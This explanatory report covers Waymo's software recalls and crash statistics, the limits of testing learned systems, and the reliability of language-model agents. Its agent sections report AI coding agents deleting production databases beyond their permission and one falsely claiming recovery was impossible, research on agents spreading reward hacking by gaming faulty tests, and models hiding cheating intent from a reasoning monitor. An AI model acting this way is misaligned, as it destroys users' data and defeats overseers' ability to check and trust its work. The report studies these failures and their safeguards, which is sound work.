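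Waymo restricted freeway driving again and decided on 8 June to issue a recall. The update improved recognition of construction zones, gave them more weight relative to other freeway hazards, and slowed the car if it might be in one. Waymo also improved its handling of planned closures and gave remote staff more ways to help. Cars began returning to freeways on 25 June.

Eight more cars entered closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). Waymo released another update on 6 November to reduce the cars' exposure to closed lanes. On 9 November, three cars entered a construction closure on Route 101 near Burlingame. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter) dates that incident to 5 November, before the update. However, the recall notice quoted in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty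 Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) places it a few days after, so 9 November is almost certainly right.

At about the same time, a Waymo on Interstate 280 tried to pass police officers who were deliberately slowing traffic. California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's cars from the state's freeways from 11 November. It called them "an imminent hazard to public safety" and noted that Waymo had already taken corrective action after the May incidents, KQED reported in *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*. Waymo then stopped freeway rides in every city, but Paoletto (2026) reported in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* that it would keep testing on freeways with a specialist in the car.

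Waymo filed two recalls on 19 November. One covers closed freeway lanes, for which the company had no permanent remedy yet. The other followed a collision and covers junctions where a person directs traffic. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reported that the car had followed a police officer's directions, but that something then temporarily hid the officer. Waymo had already finished the update for this second recall on 6 November.

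| Recall filed | Problem | Cars | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Driving on while a school bus still shows its stop signals | 3,067 | Update finished 17 November 2025 |
| May 2026 | Slowing but not stopping for flooded lanes on faster roads | 3,791 | Interim measures |
| June 2026 | Driving at speed into freeway construction zones | 3,871 | Update finished 29 June 2026 |
| November 2026 | Entering closed freeway lanes | 4,488 | Freeway driving suspended |
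| November 2026 | Failing to stay stopped for police hand signals | 4,488 | Update finished 6 November 2026 |

The flood figures come from NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). News reports have mixed up some of the other totals. The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* notes that one report gave 3,871 cars for the November recalls, but that figure is from the June filing. According to Rivers, the November documents give 4,488 for each recall, apparently the whole fleet. The school-bus query covering 2,895 cars is a review, not a new recall.

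### What Waymo has said about the causes

Waymo left the "Description of the cause" box empty in both the school-bus and the construction filings, but explained part of the cause elsewhere in them. In the school-bus filing, it was fairly specific, identifying the release, the change in prediction and the decision that went wrong. Waymo did not say whether the prediction method is a neural network, but it probably is, since neural networks are commonly used to predict what other road users will do.

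The construction filing is vaguer about the cause. Waymo attributes the May incidents to giving other freeway hazards too much priority "and/or" failing to recognise the construction zone. A car that recognises the cones but drives between them to avoid a slow lorry needs different priorities, while one that doesn't recognise them needs better perception. Waymo did not say which fault affected which of the seven cars, or what the other hazards were.

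It is also not publicly known why cars passed buses after November 2025, apart from the January incident, or why they entered coned-off lanes again after the June update. The collision with the hidden officer looks like the Cruise crash, in which the software lost track of a woman it could no longer detect. If the cause was the same, keeping an officer's last instruction in force for a while might help, but nothing Waymo has published confirms that it was.

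### Why learned behaviour is hard to repair

An engineer who changes a threshold in the radar brake's program can often read the rest of the program to confirm that nothing else depends on it.

To repair a network, engineers usually collect examples of the failure, label them correctly and retrain on the old and new examples together. The weights that produce the answer for a school bus also help produce the answers for fire engines, delivery vans and empty streets, so adjusting them to reduce the loss on buses changes some of the other answers too. Suppose the new version corrects 95 of 100 recorded failures but also changes the answer in 1 of every 100,000 other scenes, and half of those changes are for the worse. A fleet that meets 10 million scenes a day would make 50 new mistakes daily. Engineers replay recorded drives through each new version to look for such regressions, but they can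 find only the ones that occur in their recordings.

The school-bus fault was a regression, and improving one component may have been enough to cause it. Suppose a rule moves the car if the predicted probability that it is blocking a priority vehicle exceeds 0.5. The old prediction method gives 0.3 for a car facing a stopped school bus, so the car waits. The new method is more accurate on average but gives 0.6 here, so the car drives on. The rule is unchanged, and a test of the predictions alone would show an improvement.

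Engineers can also add a rule. Waymo wrote that its updated software no longer prioritises getting out of the way over staying still for a school bus. This sounds like a rule, but the company may have trained the behaviour instead. Such a rule works only if the car recognises the bus and its signals. If the software recognises them 99.9 percent of the time and the fleet meets 1,000 stopped buses each school day, about one car a day will drive past despite a perfect rule. In the January incident, the car stopped, but the rule didn't keep it there because a person told it the signals were off.

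The freeway incidents show how hard it is to know whether a repair covers the next variant of a problem. After cars drove past ramp signs in April, Waymo improved the cars' awareness of closures. In May, cars entered from the next lane by driving between cones. Waymo then worked on recognition and priorities, but cars entered coned-off lanes again in the autumn. Engineers cannot prove such a repair complete because they cannot define "closed lane" in sensor data, just as they cannot define a pedestrian.

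Conventional programs also suffer regressions, and large ones are seldom proved correct, so the difference between them and neural networks is partly one of degree. Waymo's system has an advantage over human drivers in how quickly it can be corrected, since the company changed the behaviour of 3,067 vehicles in 12 days, faster than any driving school could retrain that many people.

The most reliable repair so far has been to take the cars off the freeway. Shrinking the operational design domain in this way guarantees that they cannot enter a closed freeway lane. It also prevents Waymo from offering freeway rides, so it can only be temporary if the company wants to keep selling them.

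### The fleet's crash record

Most of these incidents did not end in a collision, and Waymo's cars appear to have a much better crash record than human drivers. TNW's *Waymo issues its sixth recall after robotaxis drove into highway construction zones* reported in June 2026 that the company claimed more than 170 million driverless miles and 13 times fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries. By November, according to Potter, it claimed 95 percent fewer serious crashes and 82 percent fewer crashes that caused any injury.

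Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025), a team at Waymo, calculated the company's crash rate in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles*. They divided the number of crashes Waymo has to report to NHTSA by the miles driven with nobody at the wheel, then compared the result with a rate for human drivers based on police records from the same cities and similar roads. Waymo's cars had 85 percent fewer crashes with serious injuries, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 39 to 99 percent. They had 96 percent fewer injury crashes between vehicles at junctions, with a narrower interval of 87 to 99 percent because these crashes are more common and provide more data.

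The same calculation gives a rough idea of the uncertainty in the June claim. If human drivers would have had 39 serious crashes over those miles and Waymo's cars had 3, the difference is 13-fold. Chance could easily produce 3 crashes if the true average were anything from 0.6 to 8.8, so the reduction would be between about 78 and 98 percent, which is a very large improvement even at the low end.

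Critics of comparisons like this object that Waymo's employees chose the benchmark, and that it includes drunk drivers and old cars without automatic braking. Di Lillo, Gode and colleagues (2024), from the insurer Swiss Re and Waymo, partly answered these objections in *Do Autonomous Vehicles Outperform Latest-Generation Human-Driven Vehicles?* They found that over 25.3 million miles, Waymo's cars led to 90 percent fewer injury claims than newer human-driven cars. Insurers have their own reasons to count claims accurately, but Waymo still took part in the study, and the benchmark still includes drunk drivers.

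A more serious limitation is that the 2025 comparison covers ordinary streets but not freeways. A good record at 25 mph in San Francisco is little evidence of how the cars handle closed lanes at 65 mph. Waymo also suspends service in bad weather, when many people still have to drive.

The comparison also counts only crashes, so a car that illegally passes a stopped school bus without hitting anyone still adds crash-free miles to the total. This matters less to somebody choosing between a Waymo and a human taxi, who mostly wants to know the chance of injury, than to a regulator, who also has to protect road workers and schoolchildren. Their risk could rise even if the average over everybody falls. A regulator could therefore accept Waymo's figures and still support California's freeway ban. The company had offered public freeway service for only a year, and its repairs had failed more than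 once.

### What a clean record can prove

Deaths are so rare that even a very large fleet says little about them. If a car has a probability p of failing in each trial, and the trials are independent, the probability of no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the largest p that is still reasonably consistent with a clean record, set this equal to 5 percent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

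For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After n trials without a failure, an engineer can say with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n. The rule also works for miles or hours.

In the United States, a little over one person dies for every 100 million miles driven. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) used a rate of 1.09 and calculated that a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that it was no worse than human drivers. If a fleet drove 170 million miles without a death, the upper bound on its death rate would be about 1.8 per 100 million miles, which is still above the human rate.

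A fleet can easily fail this test even if it is much safer than human drivers. If its true death rate were a fifth of the human rate, it would average 0.6 deaths in 275 million miles and have only a 55 percent chance of having none. After one death, the distance needed rises to about 435 million miles. The result also depends on which deaths are counted. In January 2025, a speeding car in San Francisco hit several stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo, and killed a person. This was a fatal crash involving a Waymo, but better software probably wouldn't have prevented it.

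This method can't practically show that a car meets aviation's limit of one catastrophic failure per billion hours. That would take 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 76 years for 4,488 cars driving day and night. At an assumed average of 15 mph, 170 million miles is about 11 million hours. Even with no failures in that time, the upper bound on the failure rate would be about 3 per 10 million hours, more than 250 times the aviation limit. Human drivers don't come close to meeting that limit, so it may be the wrong target for a car.

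The rule also assumes that failures are independent, and Waymo's were not. Of the 13 construction-zone entries in the spring, 12 happened on two days. Because the cars run identical software, several make the same mistake at one confusing closure, as hundreds did in the blackout. Driving a million miles past the same few closures therefore provides much less evidence than driving that distance past different ones.

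### Why each update weakens the evidence

The p in the rule of three applies to only one version of the software, so strictly speaking the count of miles restarts from zero after each update. Suppose Waymo released a new version every six weeks and the fleet drove two million miles a week. Each version would drive 12 million miles before the next replaced it. If a version had no deaths, its upper bound would be 25 deaths per 100 million miles, about 23 times the human rate.

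Successive versions have most of their behaviour in common, so discarding all the earlier miles is too harsh. An engineer might count the previous version's miles at half their value, those of the version before it at a quarter, and so on. The total then never exceeds 12 · (1 + ½ + ¼ + …) = 24 million miles, however many years the fleet drives, so the bound never falls below 12.5 deaths per 100 million miles. The factor of one half is a guess, and to lower the bound further the engineer has to show that more of the old evidence applies to the current version.

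The August 2025 release is a good reason for caution about that factor. Waymo's cars had already passed 100 million miles in July. If the company is right that the release introduced the fault, those miles could not have revealed it.

A company could get firmer evidence by changing its software less often, but it would then leave known faults in place for longer. That delay would be hard to defend for a fault like the one with school buses. Companies usually compromise by testing each update against recorded and simulated drives, then releasing it to a few cars first. Waymo installed the school-bus fix in stages. Staged release can quickly expose a common fault, but a fault that sent three cars into a closed lane, out of a fleet of thousands, would probably not show up in a small first batch.

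### Separate modules or one network

Engineers disagree about how much of a car's driving a single network should do. In a modular design, a perception system turns sensor data into a list of objects, a prediction system estimates where they will go, and a planning system chooses a path. Each passes on information that people can read. In an end-to-end design, one network turns sensor data directly into a path or steering commands. Training adjusts every layer to reduce driving errors, so engineers don't have to decide in advance what the network should represent.

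The best argument for end-to-end training is that interfaces between modules can discard information the car needs. Uber's software discarded a pedestrian's past positions whenever her label changed. Cruise's planner ignored a predicted collision between two other road users because its designers had programmed it to check only for conflicts with its own car. A network trained on the whole task could in principle learn to use both pieces of information. It also needn't produce labels that make no difference to the driving, and engineers can improve it by adding data instead of writing rules for thousands of unusual situations. Tesla, the most prominent company to take this approach, said it replaced more than 300,000 lines of code when it moved its driver-assistance system to a network in 2024.

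Defenders of modules reply that an interface gives engineers somewhere to check. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), at the driving-technology company Mobileye, proposed explicit rules for this purpose in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*. A car at speed v behind another at speed u must keep a distance of at least

v·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (v + a·ρ)²/(2b) − u²/(2B),

where ρ is its response time, a the most it might accelerate during that time, b the braking it can be relied on to achieve, and B the hardest the car in front might brake. With both cars at 25 metres per second, a response time of 0.5 seconds, and values of 2, 5 and 8 metres per second squared for a, b and B, the distance is about 41 metres. A program can enforce this whatever the network proposes. The rule is only as good as the distance and speeds it receives, though, and those come from sensors and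 often from another network.

Modules also make faults easier to find. Waymo could trace the school-bus failures to a change in prediction that disrupted a decision about priority vehicles. With a single network, engineers might have found only that it drove past buses more often after retraining. But interpretable modules did not prevent the regression. The fault was in how prediction and planning interacted, which tests of the separate modules can easily miss.

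The road record since 2025 does not settle the argument. Waymo has far more driverless miles than any end-to-end competitor in the United States, but it also uses lidar, detailed maps and remote staff, so nobody can attribute its low crash rate to the structure of its software. In October 2025 NHTSA opened an investigation of about 2.9 million Teslas after 58 reports of traffic violations, such as driving through red lights, while the company's driver-assistance system was in use. A person was supposed to be supervising those cars, and the number of reports is weak evidence of how often violations occur.

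The two designs have also become more alike. Waymo's December 2025 blog post *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* describes a large model that the company trains end to end but that also outputs objects and road layouts in readable form. A separate layer checks the path before the car follows it. In January 2026 Nvidia presented a system for Mercedes-Benz cars that runs an end-to-end network alongside a conventional safety program. Both systems resemble the simplex architecture from the taxiing experiments.

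This is probably the best arrangement available, because engineers can use a network's ability to handle unusual scenes without relying on it for everything. But a checker can only enforce rules about things it can measure. A path is a list of positions and times, so a program can test it for collisions with known objects. A path past a stopped school bus can pass that test if no child is in the way at that moment, and so can a path between two cones into an empty lane. To reject either path, the checker would have to recognise the flashing lights or the cones, which would probably require another network.

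## Language-model agents with access to working software

A language-model agent can output any command that its computer will accept, so listing everything it must never do is even harder than it is for a driving network, which can only steer, accelerate and brake.

A language model is a network trained to continue text, and by itself it produces nothing but text. Developers turn it into an agent by running it in a loop with an ordinary program:

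1. The program sends the model a text that contains the task, a list of available tools (such as "read a file" or "cancel a booking") and a record of everything done so far.
2. The model outputs text that names a tool and fills in the details, such as which file to read.
3. The program carries out the action.
4. The program adds the result to the record and sends everything back to the model.

The loop ends when the model's output marks the task as finished or the program reaches a limit. Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested coding agents in *ExpertCrowd-SWE* and found that the median run took between 33 and 166 rounds, depending on the model.

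Only the second step uses a neural network. Engineers write the other three and choose which tools and passwords the program may use.

### A domain that nobody can draw on a map

Waymo could take its cars off freeways because a program can check whether a road is a freeway. An engineer can define an agent's operational design domain as "routine maintenance of small websites", but no program can reliably check whether the next request falls inside it. The agent's inputs include user requests in any wording and every file, error message and web page it reads. "Delete the old database" can be a safe request on one server and a disastrous one on another, and the difference may depend on a note in a file that the agent hasn't opened.

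Worden (2026), in *AI and World Models*, argues that tests can't replace a theory of how a program works. He imagines a program that multiplies numbers by looking up answers in a huge table of unknown origin. If it passes 120 tests, an engineer has learned that those 120 entries are right, but nothing about the others. People trust a pocket calculator because they have a theory of how it multiplies that covers every pair of numbers, but nobody has such a theory for a network with billions of weights.

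This claim is too strong, because researchers have proved general properties of small networks, and a random sample supports conclusions about other cases from the same source even without a theory. But an agent's users, files and tools keep changing, so its next task may not come from the same source as the tests. Worden's practical conclusion is sounder: the safety argument has to cover the whole system, including an outer control that can veto whatever the network proposes.

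### Two deleted databases

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who runs a community for software entrepreneurs, was building an application with Replit, a service whose agent writes and runs code from plain-language instructions. He had told the agent not to change any code without permission, according to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database, faked data* (2025). The agent deleted the live database during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change the software.

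Lemkin then asked about getting the data back. The agent replied that a rollback, which returns the application to an earlier saved state, was impossible because it had destroyed every version of the database. Lemkin wrote in a post, reproduced by LatestLY, that he tried one anyway and it worked. The Stack pointed out that, according to Replit's introductory guide, a rollback also reverses database changes.

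The second error could have been worse than the first, because a user who believed the reply would have given up on recoverable data. Fortune (2025) reported that Lemkin suspected the agent had either made up the answer or lacked information about the recovery options. Either way, an ordinary program could have looked up which saved versions existed. A log that the agent cannot edit is better evidence of the consequences of its actions than the agent's own account.

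A similar case followed on 24 April 2026 at PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental businesses. Its founder, Jer Crane, described it in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. Cursor, a coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was working in a staging environment, a copy of the system for trying out changes, when it ran into a mismatch in login credentials. SC Media's *AI coding agent deletes production database in seconds* reported that the agent then used an access token (a kind of password for programs) with very broad permissions. With one request to Railway, the hosting company, it deleted the live database and its backups. The deletion took nine seconds and led to a 30-hour outage, according to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*.

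When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent listed the safety rules it had broken, including by guessing when it should have checked and by running a destructive command that nobody had requested. This account was more accurate than the reply Lemkin got, but the agent gave it only when asked, after the data was gone. It is also weak evidence about why the model acted as it did, because a model can produce a plausible explanation that omits the real cause.

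| | Replit, July 2025 | PocketOS, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The model's error | Deleted data during a freeze, then wrongly reported that recovery was impossible | Ran a deletion without checking what it would affect |
| What let the error matter | An agent used for development could change the live database | The token also worked on the live system, Railway asked for no confirmation, and the backups were on the same storage volume |

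Crane blamed the surrounding systems more than the model, according to TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)*. He was right about where the most reliable repair lay. Suppose an agent attempts one destructive mistake in 10,000 tasks and does 50 tasks a day. It will attempt one about every 200 days. A model with half the error rate stretches that to 400 days, but if the agent has no credential that can delete the live database, the attempt fails every time. (The numbers are made up.)

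The model was still at fault. A careful human programmer with the same token would probably have checked before deleting anything, and Lemkin's instruction to change nothing was clear. But an instruction to a language model is just more input text, so it can only make a forbidden action less likely, while withholding the necessary permission prevents it.

### Does the same agent do the same thing twice?

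Most tests of agents report an average success rate. A rate of 80 percent could mean that the agent always completes the same 80 tasks out of 100, or that it fails each task one time in five. In the first case, engineers can identify the 20 tasks it fails and avoid assigning them to it, but in the second they can't rely on it for any task.

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran agents built on 15 models five times on each of 26 simulated airline customer-service tasks and 165 questions that require web searches, files or code. They switched off the deliberate randomness in the models' choice of words where they could, but runs still differed, partly because of rounding differences on busy servers.

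If an agent succeeds on a share p of its runs at a task, its outcome consistency is

(2p − 1)²,

averaged over all tasks. It is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, 0.36 if one run in five differs from the rest, and 0 for an even split. Across the 15 models, the scores ranged from 0.55 to 0.87, according to Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*. An agent would score about 0.87 if it gave the same result every time on four-fifths of the tasks and had one odd run on each of the others.

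A high consistency score can come from regular failure, which is why the agent with the lowest accuracy, 16.7 percent, had the fifth-highest consistency, 0.80. Consistency also isn't fully independent of accuracy. An agent that succeeds on 16.7 percent of runs must score at least (2 × 0.167 − 1)², or 0.44, however its successes are spread, while one that succeeds half the time can score 0.

Rabanser and colleagues also had another model reword each task in five ways, adding the kinds of abbreviations and typos real users make but keeping the meaning the same. Agents kept between 76 and 96 percent of their original accuracy. Princeton's *Robustness on GAIA* reports that an earlier set of 12 agents kept between 60 and 94 percent on the open-ended questions alone. Most agents coped better when the researchers made a fifth of their tool calls fail. An engineer used to conventional software would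 expect the failed calls to cause more trouble than the rewording, because only the failed calls are real faults.

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* covers models released up to May 2026, and accuracy has risen since. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested newer models in November, using single questions rather than agent tasks. Most people can answer these questions, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. Each question had four close variants, and the strictest score required correct answers on all four attempts at each variant, 16 in total. *AeroCopilotBench* (2026) had agents carry out emergency procedures in a simulated cockpit, three times each. Vrdoljak and colleagues gave coding agents five attempts at each of 100 tasks, chosen because they were hard for current models.

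| Test | Model | Succeeds on a single attempt | Succeeds on every attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kelly and colleagues, 16 attempts | GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| | Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |
| *AeroCopilotBench*, 3 attempts | Qwen 3.7 Max | 58.9% | 50.7% |
| | Gemini 3.5 Flash | 59.4% | 42.5% |
| Vrdoljak and colleagues, 5 attempts | GPT-6 Astra | 23.4% | 15% |
| | Claude Opus 5.5 | 26.6% | 9% |

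Claude Opus 5.5 fully solved 47 of the coding tasks at least once, compared with only 36 for GPT-6 Astra, but GPT-6 Astra had more tasks that it solved on every attempt. Claude Opus 5.5 is therefore the better choice for a programmer who can check several attempts and keep the best, while GPT-6 Astra is better for someone who has to use whatever output they get.

The failures in the cockpit were often not due to missing knowledge. For most of the 12 models, more than half of the required steps they left out in one run were steps they carried out in another run of the same task.

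The newest models' failures are also less random than they look. If GPT-6.2 Astra's 2.2 percent of errors had occurred at random, it would have given 16 right answers in a row about 70 percent of the time, but it did so 92.4 percent of the time. The errors concentrate on particular questions, which should make them easier to find. But when one of the top 12 models failed on any attempt in a group of four variants, in most cases it failed on only one variant and answered the other three correctly every time, so an engineer who tested only those three would have found nothing wrong. This supports Worden's warning that an unsafe case can lie very close to the tested ones.

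None of these scores distinguishes minor failures, such as a misplaced comma, from severe ones, such as a deleted database. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) notes that most agent failures do little harm but a few are catastrophic, and adds recoverability to the properties that engineers should measure for systems that act on the world.

### Stating a rule and breaking it anyway

The PocketOS agent stated its safety rules when Crane asked, but those rules had not prevented the deletion. Its answer doesn't show that it would have recognised the danger beforehand, because Crane was asking about damage that had already happened.

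The Cruise robotaxi had no program that could infer from its sensor data that a woman was under the car. A language model may be able to describe a harm correctly when asked, but nothing guarantees that this description will control its actions. A good answer to a question about consequences is therefore poor evidence that an agent will take those consequences into account, which developers who test a model by interviewing it could easily miss.

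Engineers could have the program query a separate copy of the model about the consequences of each risky action before taking it, and block the action if the predicted consequences are bad. This might catch many mistakes, but the two copies have the same weights, so they may make the same error.

### Cheating that spreads from agent to agent

Developers increasingly have many agents work together and read one another's output. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments, with about 20,000 agent sessions, that measured how this can affect the agents' behaviour.

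Each agent received a programming problem with several tests, one of which expected a wrong answer, so a correct program would fail it. Agents were instructed not to write code just to satisfy a particular test, and to stop and explain if they could not complete the task as specified. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass, for example by adding a line that returned the expected wrong answer for that one input. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means getting a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading.

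Most experiments used OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna, which cheated 7 percent of the time when working alone. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared file that listed each teammate's code from the previous round and marked it "accepted" if it had passed the tests. Ninety-four percent of the agents that saw an accepted cheat in the file cheated, compared with 4 percent of those that saw only honest work.

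These two groups formed as the teams worked, so they may have differed in other ways. A more controlled experiment, using records that Vaid prepared, still found a large effect. Adding one accepted cheat to the record raised cheating from 44 to 96 percent for gpt-5.6-luna and from 9 to 86 percent for the older GPT-4.1. The 44 percent starting rate is high because the instructions included a sentence saying that code passing the visible tests is accepted. In another experiment, 30 of 68 agents working alone cheated when they saw only that sentence, compared with 4 of 68 team agents that had an empty record and did not see the sentence.

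Rejecting a cheat did not reliably stop later agents from copying it. An AI reviewer correctly rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheat in the record copied the approach. The record still contained a method that passed the faulty test.

Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the code of six neighbours but no labels. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 others always submitted honest code. Overall, 44 percent of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 percent of the rest. On one problem, cheating rose from 11 percent in the first round after the planted cheat to 30 percent three rounds later.

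Copying doesn't explain all of this. The planted agent had only six neighbours, about 3 percent of the agents whose behaviour was free to vary, so most of the first 11 percent cannot have seen its code. Vaid found a second cause in a follow-up experiment, where 14 percent of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail and none cheated when the record was empty. The comparison of 44 with 2 percent also mixes different rounds and problems. On a second problem, only the planted agents cheated.

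Even so, this is measured emergent behaviour. The weights never changed, and a test of one agent would have found it fairly honest. Rushby would reply that the spread is unsurprising once an engineer takes into account that these agents copy what has worked for others. A rough calculation supports him. If each cheating agent leads a share q of its six neighbours to cheat, it produces 6q new cheating agents in the next round. Cheating therefore grows while q is above one-sixth, and anything that lowers q below that should stop the spread.

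Warnings from honest agents reduced cheating. When an honest agent posted in the team chat that the test was faulty, the number of agents in a team setting who cheated fell from 54 of 84 to 18. In the networks, the cheating rate after three rounds was 12 percent with warnings and 30 percent without. Warnings were much less effective if they came after the record had marked the cheat as accepted. In that case, 82 percent of agents still cheated after a warning, compared with 20 percent when the record carried no label.

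The choice of model mattered even more. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. This is impressive, but it covers one model on one kind of task, and by the rule of three it only puts the cheating rate below about 4 percent. The ranking of models may also not hold in other settings. Vaid notes that Hu and colleagues, also in 2026, found that an earlier Claude model copied such cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did.

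### Why steering a network can misfire

The computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt argued in 2023 that deep learning systems are complex adaptive systems, like ecosystems, markets and traffic. The parts of such systems respond to one another and to attempts to control them, so simple interventions have side effects. For example, when a city widens a road to relieve congestion, more people drive and the congestion returns. In a neural network, training adjusts all the weights together, and the trained network then interacts with users and other software that adjust to it.

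If this is right, three standard engineering methods work less well than usual. Modularity is hard to achieve because the parts have adapted to one another. Redundancy can be a hindrance because a network often learns the same function in several places, so removing one copy changes little. Testing each part for reliability misses behaviour that arises only when the parts work together.

Critics object that "complex systems are hard to control" is close to circular if people call a system complex because it is hard to control. They also point out that most of Steinhardt's examples describe a single failed attempt, while cities and central banks try again and learn from the results. Steinhardt concedes that the worst features of such systems, resistance to change and goals that nobody chose, were not yet common in neural networks when he wrote.

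Later experiments give the argument some support. As Vaid recounts, Baker and colleagues (2025) used a monitor that read a model's written reasoning and could detect reward hacking. When they made the monitor's verdict part of the training reward, models under strong training pressure kept cheating but stopped writing that they intended to. Vaid's sentence about acceptance is a smaller example, since it only explained the rules and still produced cheating.

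Steinhardt's remedies include high-quality oversight from the start of training, so that a model has no chance to learn small deceptions from careless graders. He also recommends deploying different models together, since they are less likely to fail in the same way. Mixing models would help with the problem of identical copies that stalled the robotaxis, and Claude's refusal to copy cheats suggests that a mixed team might resist cheating better. Vaid's networks contained only one model, so they did not test this. However, models from different companies are less independent than they seem. Kelly and colleagues describe one group of four variants in which 15 of 18 models, from three companies, failed on the same variant.

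### Limits that hold whatever the model outputs

If nobody can predict how an agent will respond to training, instructions or teammates, the most dependable safeguards are outside the model, like the simplex architecture that guarded the taxiing aircraft. Engineers have four well-established methods for building such safeguards, all older than language models.

Least privilege means giving a component only the permissions its job requires. An agent whose credentials do not allow it to delete the live database will not delete it, whatever text it reads. This guarantee holds for every input, provided that the access controls have no flaws and the agent cannot obtain other credentials. Working this way is less convenient, because engineers have to predict which permissions each task needs, and the agent gets stuck when they omit one.

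Least privilege doesn't help when the job includes the dangerous action. In the airline tests, the most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount, and a customer-service agent has to be able to issue refunds. Engineers can still limit the damage. If the payment program caps each refund at $200 and each day's total at $2,000, the agent cannot lose more than $2,000 a day through refunds, even if every one is wrong.

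A second method is to make actions reversible. A Claude Code agent deleted a programmer's database for DataTalks.Club, an online course platform, while trying to remove duplicates. The hosting company restored the data within 24 hours. According to TechRepublic's *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company's Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails*, the programmer, Grigorev, then added more backups in more places, daily tests that they could be restored, and a setting that blocks deletion, all of which left the agent itself unchanged.

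Backups must be stored where the agent cannot change or delete them, as PocketOS discovered. Restoring a backup loses any work done since it was made, which could be up to six hours of work if the system makes one every six hours. Backups work best for sudden, obvious damage. If an agent enters slightly wrong prices for a month, the backups made during that month will contain wrong prices too. Backups also cannot recall a sent email or make leaked data secret again.

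Engineers can also separate test systems from live ones. Replit began doing this automatically after Lemkin's loss, and added a mode in which the agent can plan but not act. Maintaining a second copy of everything costs money, and the copy never behaves exactly like the original. PocketOS had a separate staging environment, but the separation failed because the token worked in both the staging and live environments.

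The last method is to have a person confirm destructive steps. Railway's system would have been safer with even one such confirmation. But a person who has to approve everything soon stops reading the requests. Claude Opus 5.5 takes a median of 160 rounds per coding task, so spending ten seconds on each would take about 27 minutes, and nearly every request would be harmless. The Uber operator in Tempe similarly had to watch for rare problems. Asking only about deletions, payments and messages to outsiders is better, but somebody has to list the dangerous commands in advance. The person also needs to see what the command will affect, based on information from the system itself rather than the agent's description.

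Permission limits would not have stopped the cheating in Vaid's experiments, because the agents needed permission to write code and used it to write bad code. Vaid suggests accepting work only after it passes hidden tests, and letting honest agents' warnings reach the team before the work is accepted. Somebody still has to make sure the hidden tests are correct.

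## Aviation's draft standard for machine-learned components

Before an airliner can carry passengers, its maker has to convince a regulator that its software is safe. The accepted method assumes that people wrote the software to meet requirements, but a neural network learns its behaviour from data. SAE International and EUROCAE, which publish technical standards for aerospace in the United States and Europe, formed a joint committee in 2019 to write a standard for learned components. The standard is numbered ARP6983 by SAE and ED-324 by EUROCAE.

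### What the existing rules require

SAE International's *Guidelines for Development of Civil Aircraft and Systems* (ARP4754, last revised in December 2023) covers whole systems, and DO-178C, published in 2011, covers software. Engineers who follow DO-178C give a program a design assurance level based on how bad its failure would be, rather than calculating how often it will fail. The level determines how many objectives the developers have to meet.

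| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | How much of the code the tests must exercise |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 | Every condition, shown to change the outcome by itself |
| B | Hazardous | 69 | Every decision, with each possible outcome |
| C | Major | 62 | Every statement |
| D | Minor | 26 | No requirement |
| E | None | 0 | No requirement |

Suppose a warning horn must sound if the aircraft is below 800 feet with its landing gear up. A designer turns this into a low-level requirement, which specifies the signals to compare, and a programmer writes a line of code that compares them. From level C upwards, developers must keep records that link the original requirement, the low-level requirement, the code and the tests in both directions. An inspector can follow the links forwards to find a requirement that nobody implemented, or backwards to find code that no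 requirement calls for.

The tests then have to exercise the code. At level A, three tests are enough for the horn. One checks that it sounds when the aircraft is low with its gear up. The other two change either the altitude or the gear position and check that the horn stays silent.

*Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* (Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel, 2022) explains why a network cannot meet these demands. A network's code is mostly loops that multiply and add. Its behaviour comes from its weights, and nobody can link a particular weight to a requirement such as "recognise a stop sign". Test coverage can be measured but is nearly useless, because almost any input runs the same code. The paper cites an experiment in which one randomly chosen input exercised all of a network's code. A developer could therefore meet the coverage objective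 with a single picture and learn almost nothing about how the network handles others.

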